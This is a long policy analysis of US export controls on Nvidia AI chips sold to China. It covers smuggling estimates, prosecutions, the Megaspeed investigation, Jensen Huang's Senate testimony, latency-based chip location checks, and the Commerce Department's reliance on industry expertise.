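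Scripps News' *Nvidia chip sales to China put commerce secretary under Senate scrutiny* (2026) reported that senators would question Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick about Nvidia's chip sales to China. He was due to testify on December 17. By then, insiders had accused him and his deputies of impeding smuggling investigations, according to CBS News' *Lutnick, deputies impeded probes into Nvidia chip smuggling, insiders say*.

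### Would sales keep China dependent?

The companies' main argument is that blocking these sales would help Huawei. Chinese developers who use Nvidia's chips write their programs for Nvidia's software, and switching to another company's chips takes time and money. The companies argue that a ban would force developers to switch anyway, giving Huawei customers, revenue to spend on better chips, and a growing body of software. On this view, selling China an American chip that is good but not the best keeps its developers tied to American technology and holds Huawei back. Lutnick adopted the argument in July 2025, when he said on television that Washington should sell enough for Chinese developers to become "addicted" to American technology.

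Opponents of the sales reply that China lacks good AI chips and that selling them fills the gap. The Congressional Research Service set out both positions and added that China already had policies to favour domestic suppliers as they improved. In 2014, eight years before the AI chip controls, Beijing announced its plan for a world-leading chip industry. The controls can't have created that ambition, though they may well have made it more urgent.

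In the short run, each H200 sold to China may take a sale from Huawei if Huawei has chips it can't sell, but if Huawei already sells everything it can make, the H200 only adds to China's computing power. The evidence for 2025 suggests that Huawei was short of chips rather than customers. Kessler told a House subcommittee that June that Huawei could make no more than 200,000 advanced AI chips that year. His agency later approved the sale of 580,000 H200s, nearly three times as many. Some experts also considered high-bandwidth memory, which the US restricts, a bottleneck for Huawei's Ascend chips. Huawei has presumably expanded production since then, but the approved sales would probably still have added far more to China's computing power than they took from Huawei's sales.

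The software part of the argument is stronger because it doesn't depend on how many chips Huawei can make this year. A developer who has rewritten their code for Huawei's Ascend chips might not return to Nvidia later. Semafor, citing The New York Times, reported in May 2026 that Chinese technology companies were increasingly using homegrown chips. Huang had warned of this shift, but it happened while Washington was allowing those companies to buy H200s, so American controls can't be the whole explanation.

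The biggest problem for the dependence argument is that China can't become dependent on chips that Beijing won't let its companies buy. After the US approved the H20, the Chinese government raised security concerns about it and effectively blacklisted another chip that Nvidia had designed for China. In September 2025 it also ruled that Nvidia had violated a 2020 antitrust settlement, which requires Nvidia to let Chinese customers buy a year's supply of its chips. Beijing then resisted the H200 in the same way.

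Beijing may have blocked the chips partly to protect Huawei. If so, it shares Huang's view that Nvidia's sales would hurt Chinese chipmakers, and his economic reasoning is sound even though the policy based on it has failed. The Congressional Research Service suggested another motive, that China was using its objections to press for better chips and more technology.

China's dependence on US chips is also useful to Washington only if Washington is willing to cut off the supply. When it has blocked sales, Nvidia has designed a substitute chip or lobbied to have the sales restored. The 2020 antitrust terms further weaken the threat of a cutoff, because a company with a year's supply of chips in stock has time to adjust.

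The argument also has no obvious stopping point. When China turned away the H20, Huang said he planned to sell it a more advanced chip, and Trump approved the H200. China then held back the H200 as well, and the same reasoning would justify offering Blackwell. Lawmakers asked Huang about selling Blackwell in December 2026, and he said Nvidia would "of course comply" if the government wanted 25% of those sales too.

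## Diverted chips, location tracking and what only the seller knows

Export licences cover only the sales that companies report to BIS. Chips also reach China without a licence, often after a first sale that looked legal. To detect these shipments, BIS has to trace where the chips went after they were sold. The companies that sold them have most of the records, but no single company has all of them.

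### A chip's path to the data centre

Nvidia designs its chips, a contract manufacturer (usually TSMC in Taiwan) makes them, and companies such as Super Micro, Dell and Lenovo build them into servers. Server makers sell to data centres directly or through distributors, who may sell to other resellers. The data-centre operator then uses the servers or rents them out. Nvidia can be three or four sales away from the company that runs the chip. In AP's *Jensen Huang acknowledges Nvidia chip smuggling in bruising Senate hearing* (2026), Huang said the problem was "somewhere down the road, from our customers' customers' customer."

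| Party | What its records show | What it usually can't see |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | Sales to server makers and distributors, serial numbers, requests for support | Resales that nobody reports |
| Server maker | Which chips are in which server, and the first buyer | Where the server goes after that |
| Distributor or reseller | Order, payment and delivery address | Whether the buyer is a front |
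| Freight company | Declared contents, value and recipient | Whether the declaration is true |
| Data-centre operator | Installed machines and the customers who rent them | What customers do elsewhere |
| Bank | Who paid whom | What the payment bought |

An investigator who had all these records could follow a server from factory to data centre. But the companies don't routinely share them, and a smuggler needs to falsify only one record to hide where a server went. BIS can demand records from American companies, but a reseller in Malaysia has much less reason to answer.

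BIS also has very few people abroad. Researchers at the think tank CNAS noted in 2023 that a single BIS officer covered all of Southeast Asia and Australia. When inspectors visit a site, they see only what is there that day, and the servers can be moved the next morning. Huang told the Senate that servers often stay boxed for weeks or months before anyone sets them up. An inspector who counts sealed boxes doesn't know what is inside them, and boxed servers are the easiest to move.

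BIS therefore relies on sellers to check their customers and report what they find. Nvidia has mixed incentives to do this well. It earns as much from a chip that ends up in Shenzhen as from one that stays in Singapore, and the more it learns about a doubtful customer, the more sales it may have to give up. But knowingly supplying a smuggler is a crime, and a scandal could bring much stricter rules.

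### Nvidia's denials and the outside estimates

In May 2025 Huang told reporters in Taipei that there was no evidence that any AI chips had been diverted. He pointed out that Nvidia's largest systems weighed nearly two tons and said customers monitored themselves carefully because they wanted to keep buying. NPR's *What we learned from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony* (2026) described this as the company's long-standing position.

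A month later, Erich Grunewald and Tim Fist estimated in a CNAS report that smugglers had taken between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024, with a median estimate of 140,000. They worked from indirect evidence, including press reports of individual deals, which is why the top of the range is more than ten times the bottom. The estimate is good evidence that smuggling was large enough to matter, though it gives only a rough idea of the number of chips.

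The Financial Times instead examined sales contracts and company filings and interviewed people involved in the trade. It reported in July 2025 that at least $1 billion of restricted Nvidia chips had reached China in three months. At an assumed $30,000 per chip, that is about 33,000 chips, or roughly 133,000 over a full year. The annual figure is close to the CNAS median, but the two cover different periods, and black-market prices may well be above $30,000. Nvidia replied that building data centres from smuggled chips was a losing proposition because the company supported only authorised products. The lack of support may make smuggled chips less useful, but Nvidia's reply doesn't contradict the report that people were buying them.

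C4ADS (2026), a non-profit that investigates illicit trade, mapped the routes of diverted chips but did not estimate the total diverted. In September it described purchases by universities, shipments through Southeast Asia, and the ownership of a company that had imported $4.6 billion of chips and was already under US scrutiny.

Tom's Hardware reported that illicit imports were estimated to make up only a fraction of China's total computing power, but that even small gains can matter to developers of the most advanced models. Smuggling may also have supplied China with more chips of this class than the H200 licences did, because Beijing was blocking most of the licensed sales.

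### What the prosecutions found

Criminal cases involve far fewer chips than the estimates, but the evidence is more specific. In December 2025 the Justice Department announced Operation Gatekeeper, an investigation of a network that had smuggled at least $160 million of H100 and H200 chips, according to Arnold & Porter's *DOJ Announces Shutdown of Major China-Linked AI Tech Smuggling Network* (2025). At $30,000 per chip, that is about 5,300 chips, roughly half the lowest CNAS estimate for 2024.

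The network could move chips without hiding a two-ton rack. The Wire China reported that after BIS agents stopped one shipment in Atlanta, a man named Hsu switched to a group of warehouses near New York. BIS investigators allege that workers there opened shipments from Lenovo and relabelled the Nvidia chips with the name of a fake company. Lenovo's records would presumably show an ordinary sale to an American address. According to the Department of Justice, another defendant, Yuan, discussed giving US authorities false information about the final customer. At the time of the announcement, Hsu was awaiting sentencing, and Yuan and a third man, Gong, were in custody awaiting further proceedings.

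In another case, prosecutors alleged that four men used a fake real estate business in Tampa to send hundreds of Nvidia chips to China through Malaysia, according to Bloomberg Government's *US Accuses Four of Smuggling Advanced Nvidia Chips to China* (2025). In March 2026, the Justice Department charged three men tied to Super Micro, including a co-founder, over alleged smuggling worth billions of dollars, the largest accusation so far. Super Micro buys directly from Nvidia, so Nvidia can't blame every case on unknown buyers far down the supply chain.

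Days later, Senators Elizabeth Warren and Jim Banks asked Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick to investigate whether Huang's remarks had misled officials into licensing chip sales to China, according to Reuters' *US lawmakers ask whether Nvidia CEO's smuggling remarks misled regulators* (2026). The remarks probably didn't mislead BIS's enforcement staff, who had been investigating one of Nvidia's customers since 2024. Political appointees and the president may have given Huang's assurances more weight, but there is no public evidence of how much.

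By November 2026 the Trump administration had charged 17 defendants in six semiconductor smuggling investigations, according to a joint statement by the Department of Commerce and Department of Justice (2026). The departments also said that penalties in export control cases of all kinds had risen eighteenfold since the Biden administration. But penalty totals are a poor measure of enforcement on AI chips. Fortune (2026) counted nearly $420 million in penalties and forfeitures over 12 months for smuggling chip technology to China. About 83% of that came from two cases, one against Applied Materials over chip-making equipment ($252 million) and one against Cadence over chip-design technology ($95 million).

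### What Nvidia knew about Megaspeed

Megaspeed, the Singapore data-centre company whose chips several departments wanted to restrict, would be a much larger case than Operation Gatekeeper if the suspicions are right. It bought at least $4.8 billion of Nvidia-based equipment from June 2024 to February 2026, according to trade records cited in YAC News' *U.S. officials restricted Nvidia chip-smuggling inquiry after lawyer's call* (2026), a small outlet's summary of reporting by Bloomberg and The New York Times. That is 30 times the value of the chips in Operation Gatekeeper. The records don't show whether any of the equipment later left Megaspeed's data centres. Megaspeed denies wrongdoing, and prosecutors have not charged it.

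Commerce opened its investigation in 2024. It said in the joint statement that it had spotted suspicious activity through its own monitoring, so Nvidia apparently did not have to point out the customer. Investigators still needed Nvidia's records, and in May 2025 they asked the company for information on its direct and indirect sales to Megaspeed. In June, Nvidia put Megaspeed on its "no sell" list. That same month, BIS agents and Singaporean police inspected a Megaspeed site and interviewed its chief executive, Alice Huang, who is not related to Jensen Huang. The departments didn't say what the inspectors found.

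Greenwood and Cameron report in *Trump Admin Threatens Action Against Megaspeed Amid Nvidia Scandal* that Singapore had started its own investigation that February into possible false declarations connected to server purchases. Singapore's government said the case had nothing to do with espionage. Alice Huang left Megaspeed at the end of August 2025.

Jensen Huang gave senators a different reason for the "no sell" decision. He said that Nvidia had tried to check shipments to Megaspeed but came to suspect that Megaspeed didn't want every box inspected, AP reported. Tim Teter, Nvidia's general counsel, then stopped the sales. Both accounts may be true, since a request from federal investigators would give any company a reason to check a customer more closely. But Jensen Huang testified that he first learned of the government's investigation in 2024. Nvidia therefore didn't cut off Megaspeed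 until at least five months after he learned that officials suspected diversion, and he made his Taipei statement during that time.

Huang's statement that there was "no evidence" was misleading, even if it was technically right because an investigation is not proof. Nvidia had a customer under federal investigation for diversion, and it had much better access to the sales records than the public did. Listeners would have had a very different impression if Huang had said that the company knew of suspicions and was checking them.

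Bloomberg found that Megaspeed imported another $787 million of Nvidia chips after Nvidia cut it off in 2025 (Stanciuc, 2026, *Megaspeed imported $787m of Nvidia chips after the 2025 ban*). Server makers and resellers may have supplied some of them from stock or under earlier orders. A "no sell" list depends on Nvidia's control over these intermediaries, which Nvidia says is limited. Nvidia's lawyer had told a White House official that the company had cut off Megaspeed and that Alice Huang was "not as important" there as she claimed, although she had been its chief executive.

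### The lawyer's call to the head of BIS

During the investigation, Teter called Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS. Weeks later, someone at the Commerce Department told the investigators to clear all contact with Nvidia through Kessler, according to reporting summarised by YAC News. They received a separate order not to name Megaspeed in external communications. The department has not said who gave the first order or whether either order affected the case.

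This matters because the investigators needed information from Nvidia. If they had to ask a political appointee before approaching the company, and the company's lawyer could call the same appointee directly, Nvidia could reach the appointee more easily than the investigators could reach Nvidia. But YAC News notes that the order of events doesn't prove that the call caused the instruction. The instruction may instead have been a stricter version of an existing policy, since Kessler had told all BIS employees in March 2025 to limit their conversations with companies.

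In August 2025 Teter emailed the agents, saying that Kessler had given Nvidia permission to contact them. *Commerce halted its Megaspeed probe after Nvidia's lawyer stepped in* (Stanciuc, 2026) summarises The New York Times' account of what followed. The agents refused a meeting and forwarded the emails to Kessler, who, according to a Commerce official, told them to keep following procedure strictly. Some officials still thought the contact had breached procedure and could taint the case. The Justice Department then asked Commerce to pause its work, and took over.

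In their joint statement, the two departments said that Justice had taken the lead in the criminal investigation after the June inspection, but did not mention Teter or a pause. The transfer may have been normal, since the Justice Department handles criminal prosecutions. Nvidia said that Teter had contacted the department to provide information, understand the rules and help stop illegal shipments. A BIS spokesman said the bureau conducts all enforcement "strictly by the book".

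Public Trust Tracker's *Commerce Department's Megaspeed export-control inquiry and its transfer to the Justice Department* (2026) notes that the most serious claims come from unnamed sources and that there are no public charges or court filings. In December, CBS News reported a broader allegation, quoting a source who said that smuggling cases "died inside Commerce" and that investigators had turned to the FBI. If several sources are independently describing the same pattern, the allegation deserves more weight than the Megaspeed emails alone would give it. But the sources could also be the same few unhappy officials talking to several news outlets.

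### Huang's testimony in December 2026

On December 3, 2026, about a week and a half after Nvidia reinstated him, Huang told the Senate Banking Committee, "Regretfully, I do believe that computers are being smuggled with our chips in it." NPR reported that he had never publicly acknowledged this before. He still maintained that Nvidia had complied with all export control laws and had never knowingly diverted its chips. He also said Nvidia had not found proof that Megaspeed smuggled any, but was still investigating. Huang said Nvidia was working to strengthen its safeguards, according to *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security* (Mollman, 2026).

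Nvidia can follow the rules and still have customers who smuggle its chips, especially as many of the restrictions depend on what the seller knew. Huang changed his account of the facts without admitting to an offence. At the hearing, Warren accused him of lying to the public and investors (Hendrix, 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*). To show that he lied, investigators would need to establish what he had seen by May 2025, and most of the relevant documents belong to Nvidia. The committee's chairman, Tim Scott, said he would demand that the company preserve them.

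Huang also said that the company was learning about Megaspeed's possible affiliates "through media reports, just as you are." If this is true, journalists with trade records had apparently found out more about one of Nvidia's large customers than Nvidia had. That is awkward for a company that had asked the government to trust its customers to monitor themselves.

### Timing a chip's reply

A chip could instead report roughly where it is. The best-known method relies on the fact that no signal travels faster than light, which covers about 300 kilometres in a millisecond. A trusted server at a known location sends the chip a random number. The chip signs it with a secret key stored inside it and sends it back, and the server measures how long this took. The signal had to travel both ways, so:

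**Maximum distance = 300 km × round-trip time in milliseconds ÷ 2**

If a server in Singapore gets a reply from a chip in 6 milliseconds, the chip can be at most 900 kilometres away. It can't be in Hong Kong, which is about 2,600 kilometres from Singapore, because a reply from there would take at least 17 milliseconds. The chip is probably much closer than 900 kilometres, because light travels through optical fibre at only about 200 kilometres per millisecond, cables rarely run in a straight line, and the chip needs time to compute its signature. These delays can only make the chip seem farther away than it is.

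A slow reply is much less informative. A chip in Johor, just across the water from Singapore, might take 30 milliseconds to answer because the network is busy or its owner has deliberately delayed the signal. The formula then gives a maximum distance of 4,500 kilometres, a range that includes Hong Kong and much of mainland China. So the method can show that a chip is not in China, but a slow reply doesn't show that it is. Servers in several cities would help, since a chip only has to be close to one of them to be cleared.

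The method also works less well close to China. Hanoi is only about 150 kilometres from the Chinese border, so a server there would need to get the chip's reply within roughly 1 millisecond, including the chip's computing time, to rule out that the chip is in China. Malaysia and Singapore are far enough away for the method to work with a comfortable margin.

The method works only if the key stays secret. Anyone who extracted it could put an ordinary computer near the server to answer for a chip that was already in Shanghai. A chip also can't answer without power and a connection, so a missing reply could mean that it had broken down, that its owner had blocked the connection, or that it was still in its box, as Huang said many are for weeks or months. Location checks therefore miss one of the best opportunities for diversion, the period before the chip is installed.

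They also can't show who is renting a chip, so BIS would still need data-centre operators' customer records for that.

### Nvidia's objections and its own software

In the summer of 2025 Nvidia was fighting proposals to make such checks compulsory. The main one was the Chip Security Act, which Congress had still not passed by December 2026. Nvidia had said it could not track its products after selling them. In August its chief security officer, David Reber, argued on the company's blog against back doors and "kill switches", which would let someone disable a chip remotely. He said they would help hackers, create a single point of failure in important systems, and damage trust in American technology. He distinguished them from optional software under the owner's control, such as find-my-phone features.

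The concern about trust was real, as China's internet regulator had summoned Nvidia a few days earlier to explain alleged back-door risks in the H20. The hacking argument is also strong against a remote shut-off, because a stolen code could disable thousands of chips that hospitals or banks depend on. It is much weaker against a location check, which only requires the chip to respond to a query. Nvidia's post mostly criticized the shut-off, which is the more dangerous idea, and readers could easily have thought that both carried the same risk.

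In December 2025 it emerged that Nvidia had built its own location software, which customers could choose to install on their servers. The software would collect data on the chips' condition and estimate the chips' location from delays in communicating with Nvidia's servers. It would work first on Blackwell chips, which have better security features than earlier generations. Nvidia said the software could read data from the chips but not control them.

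| Objection | What the software answers | What is left |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia can't track chips after a sale | It can estimate the location of a chip if the owner cooperates | Smugglers won't cooperate |
| A shut-off would help hackers | The software has no shut-off | The objection still applies to any law that requires one |
| Owners should be in control | Owners decide whether to install it | A compulsory check would take away that choice |
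| Foreign buyers would lose trust | Buyers who are worried can refuse it | They couldn't refuse a compulsory check |

The software undermines the claim that tracking is technically impossible, at least for newer chips. It does not settle whether tracking should be compulsory. The reasons customers find it acceptable also make it a poor defence against smuggling, because a company that plans to send its servers to Shenzhen will not install it. The software also did not at first cover older H100s and H200s, the chips in Operation Gatekeeper.

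Nvidia could make the software more useful without a new law by requiring large customers in high-risk countries to run it as a condition of further sales. Honest operators would lose little, and Nvidia would know to investigate those that refused. Some buyers might turn to a competitor, which is one reason Nvidia might want the government to impose the same condition on AMD.

Nvidia would still see the results before BIS did, because the software communicates with Nvidia's servers. BIS could run its own timing servers, or require companies to report when a chip fails to respond or responds too slowly to rule out that it is in China. Many alerts would be false alarms, but BIS has one officer for a whole region and needs some way to choose which data centre to visit. A list of several hundred chips that stopped responding in the same week would be a good place to start.

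## Whether the agency depended on the firms for technical knowledge

BIS needs companies' records to trace a chip after its first sale. It is less clear whether BIS needed companies to tell it which chips to restrict. An agency may give a company what it wants because the agency doesn't know enough to argue, because it shares the company's interests, or because the president ordered it to. The published rule can look the same in each case.

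### Four explanations

The economist George Stigler argued in *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971) that industries generally acquire regulation and that it mainly works to their benefit. Politicians want votes and money, which an industry can supply in return for favours such as protection from competitors. On this view, it hardly matters how much regulators know about chips, because even a BIS staffed by engineers would loosen a limit if the industry wanted it badly enough.

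In *Lobbying as Legislative Subsidy* (2006), Richard Hall and Alan Deardorff argued that lobbyists mostly approach legislators who already agree with them, and supply facts, analysis and labour that let those legislators do more of what they already wanted. They wrote about Congress, but agency officials are short of time and expertise too. If the theory carries over to BIS, a company should have most influence when it helps officials with a task they want done, and very little when it asks them to drop the task. Its influence should also grow as the agency loses staff.

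Companies tend to prefer a third explanation, that BIS knew enough to act but consulted them too little. The fourth is that the White House or the Commerce Secretary overruled the agency's staff.

| Explanation | What the rules should look like | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Industry interest (Stigler) | Loose limits, and rules that shield large US firms from rivals | Costly restrictions on the biggest firms |
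| Reliance on companies' expertise (Hall and Deardorff) | Companies win where officials share their aims and lack staff | Limits that officials set from public or government data |
| Too little consultation | Strict limits with avoidable mistakes | Evidence that companies helped to shape the drafts |
| Orders from above | Sudden changes that follow politics | Changes that follow new technical findings |

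These can overlap. A president who overrules BIS, for example, may have got the arguments from a company.

### Computer speed limits in the 1990s

The government faced a similar problem in the 1990s with powerful computers. It rated them in millions of theoretical operations per second (MTOPS), which, like TPP, anyone could calculate from a machine's design without running it. From 1996 it sorted countries into tiers. In the tier that included China and Russia, civilian buyers could get computers up to a certain speed without a licence, and the government raised that speed five times in the next six years:

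| Date | Limit for civilian buyers (MTOPS) |
|---|---|
| January 1996 | 7,000 |
| July 1999 | 12,300 |
| February 2000 | 20,000 |
| August 2000 | 28,000 |
| January 2001 | 85,000 |
| January 2002 | 190,000 |

Computer makers including Dell, IBM and Intel lobbied for higher limits through the Computer Coalition for Responsible Exports. They argued, correctly, that processors were improving so fast that the limits would soon cover ordinary business machines. They also argued that foreign buyers could get such machines elsewhere, but that claim needed evidence.

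GAO, then called the General Accounting Office, looked for that evidence in 1998. It found that officials had based the 1996 change largely on a Stanford University study, which concluded that the government could no longer control such computers. GAO said the study lacked the data to support this conclusion and had not assessed what countries of concern could do with the machines. GAO also found that subsidiaries of American companies dominated the overseas market and had to follow US rules. In 2002 it criticised the increase from 85,000 to 190,000 MTOPS on similar grounds, because the president's justification focused on the computers' availability and neglected their military uses.

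GAO criticized the measure itself in 2000, reporting that limits on single machines did little to stop a buyer from linking several weaker ones. BIS tried to fix the same weakness for AI chips in 2023 with its density limit.

The 1996 rules also left exporters to work out whether a buyer was civilian or military. That year Silicon Graphics sold four computers to a Russian nuclear weapons laboratory. Congress responded by requiring companies to give notice before selling computers above 2,000 MTOPS to countries in that tier.

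Hall and Deardorff's theory fits this episode well. The Clinton administration already wanted to promote exports, and the coalition gave it arguments for doing so. But the weakest evidence came from a university, which suggests that officials can find support for a conclusion they want without a company's help.

### BIS's budget and staff

BIS had a budget of about $191 million in 2024. GAO calculated that its funding had roughly doubled since 2013, a rise of 52% after inflation. The Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations' *The U.S. Technology Fueling Russia's War in Ukraine* (2024), on the other hand, described the budget for core export control work as essentially flat since 2010. The subcommittee took this from a letter by BIS, which was asking for more money at the time, but GAO's staffing figures largely support it:

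| | 2013 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| All funded posts | 403 | 585 |
| Export Administration (rules and licences) | 217 | 218 |
| Export Enforcement | 171 | 247 |

More than half of the 182 new posts went to an office that screens foreign technology coming into American networks and products. The part of BIS that writes export rules and reviews licences gained one post in 11 years, while the licence applications it processed rose from 24,782 in 2013 to 37,943 in 2023, or from 114 per post to about 174.

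These 218 posts covered every product BIS controls, along with negotiations with foreign governments, so few of them could have been for specialists in AI chips. BIS concluded in March 2024 that it needed more technical experts but did not give GAO the model behind its estimate. Its last bureau-wide workforce plan was from 2016, and the employees who had worked on it had left by the time GAO asked what had become of it.

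Kevin Wolf, the former BIS official, told a House subcommittee that the agency needed "at least a doubling" of its budget, with the people and expertise to match, according to Export Compliance Daily's *BIS Needs More Resources, 'Culture Shift,' House Subcommittee Hears* (2023). Alan Estevez, who ran BIS under President Biden, also asked Congress for more money and cited a record 1,500 end-use checks in fiscal 2023, according to WTTL's *Eztevez Asks Hill for Funds to Meet Workload*.

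A small staff doesn't by itself make an agency dependent on companies. A handful of good engineers can choose a performance limit, and BIS can borrow them from other departments. Checking thousands of buyers takes far more people, so the staff shortage probably hurt enforcement more than it hurt the choice of limits.

### Two reports from Congress

In December 2023, during a Democratic administration, the Republican majority of the House Foreign Affairs Committee published a 90-day review of BIS. The majority concluded that BIS too often put the "economic and commercial considerations of single companies before national security", which is close to a charge of regulatory capture. It blamed this partly on the agency being part of a department that promotes exports.

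The committee's evidence of favouritism was mixed. BIS approved nearly 90% of applications to export listed items to China in 2021. It also approved about $100 billion of licences in six months for sales to Huawei and the chipmaker SMIC, both on its blacklist, though a licence doesn't mean that the goods were shipped. The committee also suspected BIS of overriding other departments when they disagreed about a licence. But in fiscal 2017 to 2019, the BIS official who chaired those disputes made 412 decisions without a consensus and went against the majority of departments in only 60 of them, about 15%. None of these figures concerns the AI chip rules, which came later.

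BIS didn't respond to a request for comment on the review, according to AJOT's *Key Republican Slams Lax Enforcement of China Tech Trade Curbs*. But Kendler (2023) answered part of the review before the same committee five days later, in *Statement of Thea D. Rozman Kendler*. Kendler argued that approval rates look high because companies rarely spend time on applications they expect BIS to refuse. Even so, BIS and the other departments denied or returned about 26% of applications for China in 2022. Kendler's argument is a good reply to the approval figures, but it also means those figures can't show that BIS was strict.

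According to the review, a former official told committee staff that BIS had only one employee proficient in Mandarin while the official worked there. Officials also said that BIS routinely ignored other departments' advice on whether a product belonged on the control list, and that those departments could not appeal the decision. If this is right, BIS sometimes lacked expertise because it didn't use what the government already had. However, the committee relied heavily on former officials who wanted much stricter controls, and some claims rest on one person's memory.

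The Democratic staff of the Senate investigations subcommittee, led by Senator Richard Blumenthal, published the Senate report a year later. They were criticising an agency run by their own party, which makes their findings more credible. The report mostly covers ordinary chips in Russian weapons and four companies (AMD, Analog Devices, Intel and Texas Instruments), so it bears on AI chips only indirectly.

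The staff tested BIS's computer systems, which dated from 2006. Officers searching for a company could miss it if they typed "Inc." where the record had "Incorporated". BIS had 11 export control officers abroad, in nine countries. In fiscal 2022 and 2023 it made five end-use checks in Armenia and none in Georgia, although the four companies' combined exports to those two countries had nearly doubled between 2021 and 2022.

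The subcommittee also found that BIS let chip companies design their own compliance programmes and reviewed only four of them between fiscal 2022 and May 2024. BIS said that voluntary cooperation worked better than detailed regulation and let it get companies to act quickly when circumstances changed.

BIS also worried that the subcommittee's requests for some company records would discourage the companies from cooperating in future. This worry is the best direct evidence in either report that BIS depended on the firms it regulated. They gave it useful information voluntarily, so it had a reason not to upset them. The subcommittee said BIS ended up asking Congress to scrutinise regulated companies less. But BIS had chosen to rely on cooperation. Its officials acknowledged that no law required this, and it could issue subpoenas and inspect company records.

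Senate Democrats wanted more money as well as tougher enforcement, while House Republican leaders said the shortcomings were "not a matter of money, but political will". In response to the Senate report, a Commerce spokesman said BIS worked "diligently around the clock" despite a stagnant budget and would do better with more funding, according to Tom's Hardware's *US Senate finds Commerce Department's efforts to enact bans and sanction inadequate*.

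### Who chose the limits

The plan to restrict AI chips came largely from people outside both BIS and the chip industry. The Wire China, which interviewed more than two dozen current and former officials, traced it to two research groups, Georgetown's CSET and the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, which was created by Congress and recommended export controls on China in 2021. By that year Jason Matheny, Tarun Chhabra, Saif Khan and others from the two groups had taken jobs in the White House, where Chhabra became a key architect of the controls. Matheny left in 2022 to run RAND, a research institute that does much of its work for the government.

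President Biden had approved the controls by early 2022. According to GAO's *Advanced Semiconductor Export Controls*, BIS received information from the National Security Council that January and began developing the rule in the spring. BIS therefore had to work out how to define the chips after the White House had largely decided to restrict them.

Kendler credited BIS's own "technical experts" with identifying the chip parameters. GAO lists more sources, including Energy Department officials who knew about advanced chips, experts elsewhere in the government, and companies. BIS also consulted its advisory committee for computers and chips, but GAO describes this as research on minimising disruption to the market, which is a separate question from how much computing power China should have.

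Officials could find most of the numbers they needed on public data sheets. The main limits of 2022 and 2023 were at or just below the A100's figures. BIS noted that a chip's data sheet may give the number of operations used in the TPP formula. Goujon and Kleinhans published the results for nine chips within three weeks of the rule's release. Their figures also show why BIS used two tests. AMD's MI250 had a density of only 3.76, but it was restricted because its TPP of 5,792 exceeded the 4,800 limit on computing power. Google's TPUv4 was under that limit, with a TPP of 4,400, but its density of 7.81 was too high.

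The argument inside the government in 2023 wasn't mainly about technical facts either. The Wire China, citing one person, reported that Commerce, led by Gina Raimondo, proposed letting Nvidia sell China a chip "basically equivalent" to the A800. The other three departments and the White House refused. BIS wrote in the final rule that chips below the old limits were nearly as good for training as chips above them, so Commerce presumably knew how capable the A800 was. If the account is right, Commerce was more willing than the others to accept the risk for the sake of sales. Stigler's theory, or at least the department's trade mission, explains that better than ignorance does.

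In April 2025, officials again relied on an existing product, using the H20's memory bandwidth and link speed as the new limits. But the AI diffusion rule relied on forecasts of cluster sizes, which officials could not get from data sheets. Defense Department officials, including Michael Horowitz, also worked on that rule. Horowitz said that restricting chips too much could leave gaps in the market for Chinese companies to fill.

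Companies told GAO that BIS had consulted them too little before the 2022 rule. One complaint was that two engineers could read the same passage in completely different ways. Companies have an interest in being consulted more, but they had a point, because BIS later had to explain that it had never meant the rule to cover telecommunications equipment such as internet routers. Consulting a few network engineers could probably have prevented that misunderstanding.

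### Nvidia and the outside experts

Nvidia didn't accept that outsiders knew enough to set the limits. Five people told The Wire China that in private meetings, Nvidia's representatives often dismissed supporters of export controls as dumb or uninformed. Samuel Hammond of the Foundation for American Innovation, a right-leaning think tank, published a report on chip smuggling in March 2025, and within an hour Nvidia asked for a meeting. Hammond said the company insisted there was no evidence of diversion.

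Nvidia knows things that no think tank can find out, such as which chips it could have ready in three months. The outside experts were not neutral either, since the CSET researchers had argued for stricter controls before they joined the government. But the experts were right on several questions that matter for the rules, including the value of the H20's memory and the existence of large-scale smuggling. In August 2025 Trump suggested he might let Nvidia sell China a new chip with its performance cut by 30% to 50%. Lennart Heim, by then at RAND, pointed out that even with its performance halved, Nvidia's B300 would outperform the H100 and far exceed the 2023 limits, a comparison that did not require Nvidia's help.

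The companies that make chip-manufacturing equipment did much better under Biden than Nvidia did. They also lobbied hard, but they cooperated enough to convince many officials that "smart, targeted regulations" were possible, one person familiar with the talks told The Wire China. They continued to do a great deal of business in China. Nvidia "wanted no line to be drawn", according to a former senior Commerce official. The official thought Nvidia might have had more say over the limit if it had taken another approach.

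Hall and Deardorff's theory predicts this. Biden had told his staff to keep the controls narrow, so advice on how to do that was useful to them. Nvidia was asking them to give up the policy, so its superior knowledge of chips didn't help it much.

### The loss of staff in 2025

The Wire China reported that by September 2025 BIS had lost at least 30% of its export policy and licensing staff through resignations and cuts by DOGE, the administration's cost-cutting office. If that share applies to all 218 posts in Export Administration, it is about 65 people. Tens of thousands of licence applications were stuck. The administration had also proposed a 59% increase in the bureau's funding, but replacing experienced staff takes time.

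The losses outside BIS may have mattered more. One former official compared the result to building a nonproliferation regime "with no physicists". In April Trump fired David Feith, who led technology policy at the National Security Council, and the White House later closed his directorate, which had been central to designing the chip controls. In July the State Department closed its office for emerging technology.

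Those who remained at BIS had less influence. Three people said that its head, Jeffrey Kessler, had limited access to Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. Officials wrote that year's controls on chip-design software without BIS staff, and in 2026 officials outside BIS also wrote the November rule on renting chips.

Because President Trump had fewer specialists around him, he was more likely to hear about chips from Nvidia's Jensen Huang. In August 2025 Trump called the H20 "obsolete", and two analysts told The Wire China that this sounded very much like Nvidia's private talking points. An adviser who understood inference could have quickly explained to him why the chip's fast memory still mattered.

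The shortage of experts doesn't explain every decision, though. The administration restricted the H20 in the same month that it fired Feith, and reversed the decision three months later, when it presumably still understood why fast memory was useful.

### Which facts BIS needed from companies

BIS depended least on companies for information about how existing chips performed. It could read data sheets, ask the Energy Department's laboratories, or buy a chip and test it.

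BIS also had sources other than the firms for judging which properties matter for AI. Outside analysts recognised that memory bandwidth was important within days of learning about the H20, but BIS didn't use it in a limit on AI chips until 2025. The agency was slow to act on published knowledge. More meetings with Nvidia would probably not have helped, because Nvidia had no reason to recommend restricting its own chip's best feature.

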